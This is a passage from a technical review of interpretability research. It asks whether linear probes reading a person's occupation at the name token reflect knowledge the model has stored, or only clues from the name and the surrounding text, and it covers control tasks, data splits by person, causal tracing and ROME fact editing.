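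Suppose that 5% of mentions of Michael Jordan refer to the machine-learning researcher and the rest to the basketball player. If the words before the name are 100 times as likely in a text about the researcher, the probability that the name refers to him rises to 84%. A model that then retrieves "researcher" has used both the topic and stored knowledge. If a probe's accuracy drops when experimenters remove the preceding words, the drop therefore does not show that the probe was detecting only the topic.

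The reply works for names that several known people share, but not for a name with only one well-known bearer. A model trained on enough text about Thelonious Monk does not need a concert review to identify him, and if a match report before his name makes the probe predict "athlete", identification is unlikely to be the reason. An invented name has no bearer to identify, so any success the probe has with one must come from clues in the name or the text.

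Even for shared names, the reply shows only that the model could be looking up the person. In a text about machine learning, "researcher" is the best guess for Michael Jordan's occupation whether or not the model has learned about the researcher of that name, so a correct prediction is no evidence that it has.

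## The view that a readable attribute need not be stored there

Even if a researcher has ruled out clues in the names and the text, so that a probe's success must come from the model's weights, the result doesn't show which weights hold the fact or whether the model relies on the activation that the probe uses. On a more cautious view than lookup, a good score is therefore evidence only that information about the occupation is available at the name's last token.

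### Readable, stored and used

In a model with 32 layers, the occupation of the politician Barbara Jordan is *readable* at layer 10 if a probe on the residual stream there predicts "politician" at the token "Jordan". It is *stored* in layers 3 to 6 if the weights of those layers supplied the information. The model *uses* it if its answer to a question about her occupation depends on that information. Even a perfect probe score shows only that the occupation is readable.

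The residual stream is a running sum, so the probe's score (before the function $\sigma$) is a sum too:

$$w \cdot h^{(10)} + b = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell=0}^{10} w \cdot (a_\ell + m_\ell) + b$$

Here $e$ is the token's embedding, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention and MLP parts of layer $\ell$ add at this position. The MLPs of layers 3 to 6 might contribute most of the total, but the score would be the same if an attention head in layer 8 had instead copied the information from the word "congresswoman" earlier in the sentence.

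A researcher can compute each term separately, but a large term for layer 6 doesn't show that layer 6 stores the fact. The layer may be amplifying a weaker signal from earlier layers, as the baseball neuron in Google DeepMind's athletes study partly did. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that a transformer can hold the same information in many components. A component that strongly affects the answer may therefore be only a small part of the mechanism.

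Whether the model uses the information depends on what happens after layer 10. Write the activation as $h = u + y\,d$, where $y$ is 1 for politicians and −1 for everyone else, $d$ is a fixed direction, and $u$ is at right angles to $d$ and contains nothing about the occupation. A probe with $w = d$ recovers $y$ perfectly. An attention head that attends to this position receives

$$W_V h = W_V u + y\, W_V d$$

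If $W_V d = 0$, the head copies nothing about the occupation. If every later component also ignores $d$, a probe can still read the occupation, but the model doesn't use it.

A model may also use information that a linear probe cannot recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information that is linearly decodable. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the model's answer, using a counting task in vision transformers, which process an image as a series of tokens. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the tokens that show the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately at these tokens, but replacing the activations there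 no longer changed the answer.

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (Jackson, Li and Edelstein, 2026) gives an example closer to people's names. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, wrote 270 introductions to research articles in the role of a British or a Chinese academic. A probe on each text's average activation at layer 18 predicted the nationality with 96.8% accuracy, but the full texts showed no significant differences between the nationalities in the linguistic features measured. This is fairly weak evidence that the model didn't use the information, because a small difference could go undetected with so few texts, and there were differences at the tokens where the probe's signal was strongest. The nationality was also part of the prompt, so the model didn't need stored knowledge to represent it.

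### Control tasks

Even the claim that an attribute is readable can be wrong if the probe has simply memorised the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

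$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% with the real tags and 71.2% with the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but it could memorise random tags almost as well.

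For people, the control task gives each name one of the six occupations at random and keeps it in every passage. Suppose that 90% of test passages contain a name that also occurs in the training set, and that two probes get these (invented) results:

| Probe | Real occupations | Random occupations | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 85% | 62% | 23 points |
| With a hidden layer | 87% | 82% | 5 points |

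The highest expected accuracy on the random labels is $0.9 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{6}$, or about 92%, which a probe would reach by memorising every name it was trained on and guessing the rest. The probe with a hidden layer comes close to this, so its 87% on the real occupations could be largely due to memorisation.

The test works differently if no name occurs in both training and testing. The random label $C(n)$ of a new name $n$ is independent of the name, its activation and everything the probe has learned. Whatever the probe predicts, its chance of being right is

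$$P(\hat{y} = C(n)) = \sum_y P(\hat{y} = y) \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Every probe therefore averages 17% on the control task, however powerful it is. If a linear probe and a much larger one both reach 70% on the real task with new people, both have a selectivity of 53 points. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism of control tasks, that the best model for one is a pure memoriser that guesses the most frequent tag for unseen words. Testing on new people already prevents memorised names from raising the score, so the control task adds little beyond the accuracy expected from guessing.

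Control tasks also do not rule out name clues or context leakage. Random labels break the link between first name and occupation as well as the link between person and occupation. A probe that detected only gender and family origin, and got 40% of new people right, would still have a selectivity of 23 points. A stricter control would shuffle occupations only among people whose names suggest the same gender and origin. Those clues would then remain useful in the control task, so selectivity would measure what the probe achieves beyond them.

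High accuracy on random labels doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompting-based probe got 74.5% of randomly assigned tags right, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. Another test had suggested that this probe was the most selective of those compared. The paper questions whether success on random labels comes only from the probe, since the activations may contain information that helps. For names, a layer that represents each person very distinctly would make random labels easier to memorise. The athletes study's "hash and lookup" hypothesis predicts such layers, so low selectivity there would not count against lookup.

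Selectivity can still be useful for comparing layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can recognise individual words more easily from the first layer and use them to predict their tags. In a study of names, a probe might likewise be most accurate on the layer where surnames are easiest to recognise, even if another layer represents occupation more clearly.

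### From readability to use

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a widely cited review, points out that researchers train a probe separately from the language model, so its score gives no information about whether the model's own predictions depend on the attribute. According to the review, probing can support relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another, but showing that the model uses the property requires an intervention.

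The experiments in the review had mixed results. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so learning it could not help with the task. Probes could still predict the property. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations, and found that removing a property did not necessarily hurt the model's predictions much, even if probes had predicted it accurately. Giulianelli and colleagues, by contrast, used a probe to adjust a model's activations, which improved its predictions on sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

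Barez and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion but use stricter terminology. They do not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. An activation can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step accesses. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to test them, and they warn against concluding from a poor probe score that a property is absent. For some purposes, though, readability is enough. An auditor checking whether a model's activations contain sensitive information about people may not need to know whether the model uses it.

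Even when a model uses an attribute, a probe for that attribute may rely on different features from the ones the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down the direction of a probe that distinguishes true from false statements into sparse autoencoder units, then tested whether removing selected units changed the model's behaviour. Removing units chosen partly by how they activate changed the behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing those most closely aligned with the probe. Similarly, an occupation probe could give most weight to features for sports reporting, while the model uses something else in the same activation to answer questions about an athlete.

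### Answers assembled at the end of the prompt

The model usually produces the answer at a token after the name. In "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it predicts "basketball" at the final "of". *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) studied how the model forms the answer at that position, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, which Google DeepMind's team also used in its work on athletes. The study kept only facts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

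They used a method called direct logit attribution. Apart from a normalising step, a token's logit is the product of a fixed vector $u_t$ with the final residual stream, which is a sum over components, so each component's direct contribution can be calculated separately. An attention head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to. At the last position $i$, the part of a head's contribution that comes from the name is

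$$D_{\text{name}} = \sum_{j \in \text{name}} A_{ij}\; u_t \cdot W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The same sum over the words that state the question, such as "plays the sport of", gives $D_{\text{question}}$. Chughtai and colleagues classify a head by the ratio of these two figures for the correct answer, averaged over prompts that ask the same question about different subjects. Together with the MLP layers, this gives four mechanisms:

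| Mechanism | Ratio of $D_{\text{name}}$ to $D_{\text{question}}$ | What it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Above 10 | Facts about the person, whatever the question |
| Relation heads | Below 1/10 | Many answers of the right type, such as sports, whoever the person is |
| Mixed heads | In between | Many answers of the right type, with extra weight on the correct one |
| MLP layers at the last token | Not defined this way | Many answers of the right type |

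Subject heads can contribute facts other than the one needed to complete the prompt. When the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country, one of these heads still substantially raises the logit of "basketball". A relation head for sports raises the logits of "basketball", "tennis" and "football" by nearly the same amounts regardless of the athlete.

Adding such contributions can produce a clear answer even if none of them would be enough alone. With invented logits:

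| Next token | From the name | From the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| NBA | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| football | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The name alone leaves "basketball" and "NBA" tied, and the question alone leaves "basketball" and "football" tied. If these were the only three candidates, adding the two contributions would give "basketball" a probability of 84%. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the activation at the name contained the complete answer. If the prompt asked for an occupation, components driven by the question could narrow the choice to occupations, and fairly weak evidence from the name could then be enough to select one.

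The study does not refute the lookup view, since its subject heads take facts from the name's tokens, where Chughtai and colleagues, following earlier work, assume that early MLP layers have put them. But the results make it harder to treat one position as the only place where the model finds the answer. Some information about the person also seems to reach the words of the question before the mixed heads read it there, though the researchers did not study this rigorously. Their dataset was small and hand-written, direct logit attribution leaves out indirect effects, and in larger models relation heads may depend more on the subject.

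### Why readability still counts as evidence

Supporters of probing can reply that later layers can at least access any information that a linear probe can read at a name. Ignoring normalisation, one row of an attention head's value matrix $W_V$ could equal the probe's weights $w$, and the head would then copy exactly what the probe measures. Google DeepMind's team turned one attention head into a probe for sports, which shows that a trained model can contain such a component. A direction taken from the model's own weights is better evidence of use than one a researcher has trained, because the model already applies it.

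This reply works only if a later layer attends to the position. No layer follows the last one, which probably explains why the vision transformers' final-layer tokens could be readable without affecting the count. Similarly, an occupation that becomes readable at a name only in layer 30 of 32 has few layers left in which to influence an answer several words later.

Another reply is to use sparse probes, which have little capacity to memorise. Suppose half of 2,000 names are randomly labelled "yes" and a layer has 16,384 neurons. If the neurons behaved like independent, normally distributed random numbers, the best single neuron would classify only about 54% of the names correctly. A linear probe on all the neurons could fit every label. Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes are therefore a more reliable signal that the model explicitly represents a feature and uses it downstream.

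When a low-capacity probe succeeds, the information is more likely to be in the activation, but this does not show whether or how the model uses it. An active neuron adds its output to the residual stream, where it can affect later layers, though the effect may be small or unrelated to the occupation. Gurnee and colleagues say that probing offers limited insight into causation, and that sparse probes cannot detect features that build up over several layers. This second limitation also makes sparse probes a poor guide to which layers store a fact.

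A model probably would not develop a consistent direction for "politician", shared by thousands of people, unless the direction helped during training, but it may have helped with a different task. For example, it could make "Congress" more likely a few words after Barbara Jordan's name and still contribute nothing when a prompt asks what she did for a living.

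## What probes find when names, text and token positions are varied

A direction for "politician" shared by thousands of people could come from facts about each of them or from clues that politicians have in common. A high score on ordinary passages fits both explanations. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter can change one part of the input at a time, such as the first name or the preceding text, and see how the score changes.

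### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the expected results if the probe had only one source of information: stored knowledge of the individual, name clues or context leakage. Each entry compares the new score with the score for the full name in its original passage. "Neutral text" means the same uninformative words for everyone, such as "The next name on the list is".

| What the classifier has to work with | Stored knowledge | Name clues | Context leakage |
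|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the final name token only | Much lower | Lower | Near guessing |
| Surname only, original text | Lower, except for distinctive surnames | Lower | About the same |
| Bare name | About the same | About the same | Near guessing |
| Full name in neutral text | About the same | About the same | Near guessing |
| Original text with the name masked | Near guessing | Near guessing | About the same |
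| Invented name in neutral text | Near guessing | About the same | Near guessing |
| Two famous people with one surname, neutral text | Tells them apart | Tells them apart only if their first names differ in a useful way | Cannot tell them apart |
| Famous and obscure people, neutral text | Better for famous people | Similar for both | Near guessing for both |

If a name is replaced with "X", a probe trained on real names may fail simply because the activation at "X" is so unusual. Training a probe at the token just before the name is a simpler way to measure how much the preceding text reveals about the person's occupation, and it requires no editing. Information in these models only flows forwards, so the activation there reflects the preceding text and no part of the name.

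Invented names have no true occupation to score the probe against. One solution is to combine the first name of one singer with the surname of another, check that nobody well known has the resulting name, and label it "singer". The new name keeps any clues that the first name and surname carry separately, but it doesn't refer to anyone whose occupation the model could have learned. If the probe does much better on real singers than on these combinations, the difference probably comes from what the model has stored about the real singers.

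The best pairs of people with the same surname have first names that suggest the same gender, generation and origin. Will Smith and Adam Smith make a better pair than Michael Jordan and Barbara Jordan, whose first names suggest different genders.

Comparing famous and obscure people requires neutral text because writers introduce the two groups differently. A newspaper rarely explains who Michael Jordan is, but it will write "the local journalist" before an unfamiliar name. In original passages, such descriptions reveal the occupation, which could make a probe more accurate for obscure people and hide the effect of the model's stored knowledge.

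Changing only one thing can also be misleading, because a probe may have several sources that each suffice. Suppose an occupation probe gets these (invented) AUC scores:

| | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Neutral text | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Replacing the names lowers the probe's score by 0.04 and replacing the text lowers it by 0.08, so neither seems to matter much on its own. Replacing both lowers it by 0.31. The bottom row is the most informative about stored knowledge because the text can't help the probe there. The gap of 0.23 in that row is what real names add to the clues that any name gives.

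### Keeping a person out of the training set

None of these comparisons works properly if the probe's training data included the test people and their labels. This is likely when researchers split the Wikidata sets at random by passage. Even if only 70% of passages are used for training, a test passage whose name appears in two other passages has a 91% chance of sharing that name with a training passage.

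Let $s$ be the share of test passages whose name also occurs in training. The measured accuracy is then

$$m = s\,a_{\text{seen}} + (1 - s)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

If 91% of the test passages use names that were in the training set ($s = 0.91$), a probe that is right 95% of the time for those names and 60% of the time for new ones scores 92% overall. That score is almost no evidence of how well the probe works on new people, even though none of the test passages were in the training set.

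Gurnee and colleagues scored their probes on held-out data, but they do not mention splitting the data by person when they describe their datasets and experiments, so the same people may appear in both the training and test data. This problem is probably small for their one-neuron probes, which can memorise very little. It could be larger for Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained probes on whole activations from the same Wikidata sets and do not mention a split by person either.

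The effect may also differ between the two classes. If Kantamneni and colleagues drew a balanced "journalist" task from the original 6,000 passages, with 512 training examples from each class, they used about half of the roughly 1,000 journalist passages but only a tenth of the 5,000 others. For names with three passages, the chance that a test passage shares its name with a training passage would then be 76% for journalists and 19% for everyone else, so memorised names would mainly help the probe recognise journalists.

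If a dataset lists each person once, a random split never puts the same person in both the training and test sets. This probably applies to lists of athletes and historical figures. Google DeepMind's team split its athletes by name, and Barenholtz tested on held-out people.

Relatives often share both a surname and an occupation, like the Charlton brothers, so some experiments need a stricter split that keeps everyone with the same final name token together, in either the training set or the test set. The probe then cannot learn what a test name's final token suggests about occupation from other people who share it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2's activations at the end of historical figures' names to predict when those people had died. As well as splitting people at random, they held out whole groups, such as everyone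 from one century, and the errors grew. An occupation study cannot hold out all singers, because the probe would never learn what a singer is, but it could hold out all the singers from one country.

### Scores with and without a passage

Kantamneni and colleagues report the widest set of results on people's attributes in a fairly recent model, though only some of their 113 datasets are about people. They mostly probed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes worked best. They tried five types of classifier on the raw activations, and logistic regression most often performed best.

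The paper compares probes on the last token with probes that combine all the input tokens, using a random sample of 60 datasets, six of which are about people. The first three tasks below seem to use only a name as input, and the other three use passages from the Pile that end in a name. All figures are AUC on test data. "SAE" stands for sparse autoencoder, here a version with an average of 408 active units.

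| Task | Raw, last token | Raw, all tokens joined | Raw, all tokens weighted | SAE, last token | SAE, mean | SAE, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figure: American | 0.990 | 0.977 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.883 | 0.985 |
| Historical figure: politician | 0.750 | 0.698 | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.613 | 0.738 |
| Athlete: basketball | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 0.988 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Wikidata: journalist | 0.961 | 0.787 | 0.935 | 0.939 | 0.809 | 0.875 |
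| Wikidata: politician | 0.981 | 0.878 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.898 | 0.925 |
| Wikidata: singer | 0.959 | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.946 | 0.848 | 0.862 |

The basketball score is the best evidence here for stored knowledge. The input is a bare name, so no text can give the sport away, and the paper does not mention removing athletes whom the model failed to recognise. A simple calculation shows how much the model would have to know. Suppose it knows a share $q$ of the people in each class, and the probe gives them extreme scores in the right direction and everyone else the same middle score. A pair of people can then only go wrong if the model knows neither, and such a tie counts as half right:

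$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{(1 - q)^2}{2}$$

An AUC of 0.995 corresponds to $q = 0.9$. If name clues did not contribute to the score, the model would have to have stored the sport of about nine in ten athletes.

Clues in the names probably play some role, though the paper has no classifier trained on the athletes' names alone to show how large. Google DeepMind's athletes study suggests their role is limited, since the sum of a name's two embeddings revealed little about the athlete's sport. But that study used a different model and included only athletes whose sport that model predicted correctly.

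The score for American historical figures is nearly as high, at 0.990, but it is weaker evidence because names are a good guide to origin, as Inoshita's classifier of short character sequences showed. A list of historical figures may also contain many people who lived before the United States existed, and names like Ptolemy are easy to rule out as American.

The probe for historical politicians does much worse, with an AUC of 0.750. By the formula above, that score would require the model to have stored the occupations of only 29% of the people. Clues alone might also produce it, since gender by itself gave 0.70 in the earlier example with invented shares. So a probe on a bare name does not always find an occupation, even in a model with nine billion parameters.

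Comparing this figure with the 0.981 for politicians in the Wikidata set does not isolate the effect of the text, because the two tasks differ in too many other ways. In the Wikidata task, the probe only has to separate politicians from five other occupations. The non-politicians among the historical figures may include generals, lawyers and monarchs, whose careers are closer to politics. The historical figures may also be less well known, and the Wikidata probe may have been trained on some of the people it was tested on. Measuring what the passages contribute would require probing the same people with and without them.

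### Single units that respond to people

Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for the single sparse autoencoder unit that best predicted each label, and had GPT-4o describe what activates it. The best unit for basketball players had an AUC of 0.943, and GPT-4o described it as responding to basketball teams, players and related terms.

The athlete neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found may have been active only because the passages were about sport. Here there was no passage, so the link between the players' names and basketball must have come from the names and the model's weights.

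The best unit for actors had an AUC of 0.830, and its description refers to "names of well-known actors and film industry personalities". The lookup view would predict a unit specific to well-known actors, but this evidence is limited because the task uses running text and a language model wrote the description. Some of these descriptions are clearly inaccurate. For example, one unit predicted whether a place is in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description refers to researchers and scientific authors.

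The best unit for classifying historical figures by gender had an AUC of 0.892 and seems to respond to women's names and pronouns. A probe could use such a unit even if the model has stored no information about the person, since first names usually indicate gender.

### Altered names and cartoon characters

A probe may depend on details of the people and names it was trained on. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the normal versions of eight tasks and scored each on 300 examples of a different kind. Three of the tasks were to identify whether a historical figure was male, American or a politician. For these, the researchers changed the form of the names or used cartoon characters instead.

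Changing the form of a name can change how it is split into tokens, so a probe that still works does not depend on the exact spelling. If the model still links the name to the person, its stored knowledge about them should still be available. But many clues in the name itself also survive, because a slightly altered "Giulia" still looks Italian.

Testing a probe on cartoon characters it wasn't trained on is no substitute for testing it on invented names, because the language model's training data probably included text about the popular characters. A politician probe that works on fictional mayors would show that the direction it found extends beyond real people, but not how the model came to represent those characters as politicians.

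Across the eight tasks, logistic regression on raw activations generalized better to the changed examples than probes on sparse autoencoder units did. The paper does not report separate results for altered names and cartoon characters, so the test does not show whether the probes relied on stored knowledge or clues in the names.

The politician task was one of those where the sparse autoencoder probe did badly, and the researchers investigated why. They took the eight units whose average activation differed most between politicians and others. One language model described the units, another ranked them by how relevant they seemed, and the researchers removed the lowest-ranked ones. If these units had picked up accidental patterns in the training data, the probe should have done better on the changed names without them.

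On two tasks unrelated to people, keeping only the top unit raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052. The result for politicians is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text says that the AUC increased by 0.077 after pruning, but concludes from this that the task needs all eight units. An appendix says that pruning failed on this task. That conclusion and the appendix make sense only if the AUC fell, so "increases" is probably a mistake.

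If the probe became less accurate without the units that seemed less relevant, those units were useful after all. The model may represent "politician" across several units, or the probe may combine indirect clues, such as the period associated with a name. Testing the same units on well-known and invented politicians with similar names would help distinguish these possibilities.

### One token or the whole passage

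Pooling, or combining the activations from several tokens, changes where the probe can look for the attribute. The table of scores covers several methods. "All tokens joined" compresses each token's activation to 20 numbers and puts these numbers side by side. For the sparse autoencoder, the probe receives either the mean or the maximum of each unit over the tokens. The "weighted" probe learns which tokens to use. Its score for an input with activations $h_1, \dots, h_T$ is

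$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t\,(v \cdot h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{r=1}^{T} e^{q \cdot h_r}}$$

where $q$ and $v$ are vectors that the probe learns, $q$ to decide how much each token counts and $v$ to predict the label.

When the input is only a name, how the probe uses the tokens makes little difference for raw activations, provided it can learn the weights. When the input is a passage, the last token clearly works best. Joining all the tokens lowers the AUC for journalists from 0.961 to 0.787. Even the weighted probe scores about 0.03 lower than the last token on all three Wikidata tasks.

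Pooling over tokens can also help. Across the 60 datasets, sparse autoencoder probes that took the maximum over tokens beat the ordinary last-token probe 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that used only the last token. The pooled probes did not beat it on any of the six tasks about people. When the ordinary probes were also allowed to pool, the share of datasets where a sparse autoencoder probe won fell to 8.7%.

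The advantage of probing the last token rather than every token does not rule out context leakage, in which words like "Senator" give the answer away. A passage often mentions several people with different occupations, and only the final name indicates which of them the label belongs to. The model's attention heads can also copy information from the relevant words to that name, where a probe may find it more easily.

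The weighted probe is also harder to train because it has about twice as many parameters as the last-token probe and at most 1,024 training examples. The comparison therefore shows that occupation is easiest to extract at the final name token, but not whether the information there came from the passage or from the model's weights.

A weighted probe that used every token except those in the name would be more informative. The name does not affect earlier tokens, so the probe's score would show how much a linear method can get from the text alone. If it reached 0.95 on the politician task, the score of 0.981 at the name would be much less impressive.

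### Can a probe tell where the information came from?

The probes described so far all predict facts about a person. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, instead trained probes to predict whether the model took its information from the prompt or from its weights. They did this for names of people, places and other things, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

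The AttriWiki dataset consists of short passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. For up to three names in each passage, the model was tested on whether it could supply the name without seeing the passage. If it could, every mention of the name was deleted and the passage ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called ...", so the model had to recall the name from memory. If it could not, the name stayed in the passage, where the model could copy it. A different name was removed from these passages so that missing names would not reveal which kind of passage it was.

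The researchers then recorded each model's activations as it wrote its answer. A linear probe, applied to a weighted average of all layers at the last token of the name, distinguished recalled names from copied ones. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.948 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.958 for Mistral-7B and 0.935 for Qwen2.5-7B. No Wikipedia article contributed examples to both training and testing. The probes also reached accuracies between 0.92 and 0.99 on two established sets of questions.

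As a control, Brink and colleagues trained ordinary text classifiers on the same passages, without any activations from the models under study. These classifiers reached F1 scores of only 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording reveals some of the answer but far from all of it. The occupation studies lack this control. A similar classifier for the Wikidata passages would show how much an occupation probe adds to what the text already reveals.

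The design has a weakness that matters for research on people. The model knows every name it has to recall and, as far as the tests show, none of the names it has to copy. At the end of a name, the probe could therefore be detecting familiarity instead of where the model got the name. Scores were only slightly lower at the first token of the answer (0.912 to 0.922 for the same type of probe), where the model has written at most the start of the name. This suggests that familiarity does not fully explain the scores, but a familiar name may already be easier to predict at that point.

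The probe also identifies the source of the name, not of an attribute such as occupation. In the prompt "the Bulls guard Michael Jordan", the name is given, but the occupation could come from the text, the weights or both. To adapt the method, an experimenter could present the same well-known people with and without their occupation stated in the text, which would keep familiarity constant. But the model may retrieve a well-known person's occupation even when the text states it, so the first condition would not isolate what comes from the prompt. Adding invented people whose occupation the text states would help, but it would bring back the difference in familiarity.

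### Comparisons nobody seems to have published

Probes for sports have been tested on bare names, in neutral text and with a split by name. Probes for occupation score well in running text, but apparently no published study tests the same people in their original passages, in neutral text and as bare names. Without such a study, one cannot tell how much of the scores of about 0.96 to 0.98 on the Wikidata tasks is due to the person and how much to the passage.

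No one seems to have compared an occupation probe with classifiers that receive only the final name token, only the surname or only the full name, all trained and tested on the same people. The closest results concern other attributes. Barenholtz predicted year of death from static word vectors, and Inoshita predicted nationality from the spelling of names.

These studies also don't test probes on invented names without a description of the person. Bogdan and Lindsey used invented characters, but described their traits in the text. Google DeepMind's team found larger MLP outputs for known athletes, which shows that the model treats known names differently, but not how often a probe would assign an occupation to an unknown name.

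An especially direct test would compare two famous people with the same surname in identical text, because neither the final name token nor the text could then explain a probe's success. Sakata and colleagues ran a similar experiment on shared names, but the surrounding text differed and they did not test occupations. No occupation study seems to report accuracy by how well known people are while keeping the text constant.

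Some of these gaps could be filled with little new work, because the Wikidata passages and their labels are public. A researcher could repeat the existing experiments with all of a name's passages in either the training set or the test set, and train a second probe at the token just before each name. Testing matched invented names and pairs of famous people would require a new dataset, though a few hundred examples might be enough to detect a large effect.

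## What interventions show about where the fact is stored and used

Even if an occupation probe detects stored knowledge, researchers need interventions to find out which weights supply the occupation and whether the model uses it at the name. In an intervention, they change activations or weights and observe how the output changes. Most of this work covers many kinds of facts, and only a small part concerns people.

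### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations on which a model's answer depends. They ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The model then usually fails to answer "Seattle".
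3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they put back the activation from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

Let $P$, $P_*$ and $P_r$ be the probabilities of the right answer in the three runs. Then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_r - P_*$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 (invented figures), the noise lowers the probability by 0.8 and restoring the single activation recovers 0.4, or half of the loss.

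The noise lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the activation at layer 15 (of 48) at the subject's last token, which for a person is the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Restoring late-layer activations at the end of the prompt also worked, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there.

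Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Restoring an early activation could bring back the answer because the activation already contains the fact, or because it contains only enough of the name for later MLP layers to look the fact up. To distinguish these explanations, Meng and colleagues restored an activation but held the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. So the low-layer activations seem to need further MLP processing, while the higher ones seem to contain the necessary information already. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no comparable difference. This is good evidence for the lookup view, in which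 MLP layers at the end of a name supply facts that the model uses.

When researchers trace MLP or attention outputs, they usually restore several neighbouring layers together, because restoring one layer alone often has little effect. The result therefore identifies a range of layers rather than a single one. The method also restores everything an activation contains, so if the answer recovers, the model used something at that token, but not necessarily the direction that an occupation probe found there.

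### Rewriting a fact in one layer

To test whether the MLP weights really hold the facts, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by editing one matrix. Within an MLP layer, a matrix $W$ turns the vector of neuron activations $k$ into the layer's output. The researchers treat $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and the output $Wk$ as the information stored under that key. They average the key for a subject, $k_*$, over 50 short random texts placed before the name, and find by optimisation an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

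$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ gives $\hat W k_* = v_*$, so the layer now produces the new output for this subject. For another key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small if the two subjects have very different keys. They call the method ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing.

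Researchers tested the editing method by inserting thousands of false facts, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was rephrased. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, consistent with the tracing results.

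One of the ROME examples concerns a person's field of work, which is close to an occupation. After the edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as working with a fellow physician and inventing a vaccine. It still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy, the same wrong field as before the edit. After edits with two other methods, it described Millikan as a medical researcher too. In this single example, the ROME edit therefore affected more than one sentence about Curie without changing the field of every scientist.

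A successful edit shows that changing these weights is enough to change the answer. The original fact could still be stored in other weights, with the new information outweighing it.

### Why tracing does not identify the best layer to edit

If editing worked by replacing the stored fact, it should work best at the layer where tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability tracing recovered around each layer, then applied ROME at nine different layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase:

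$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

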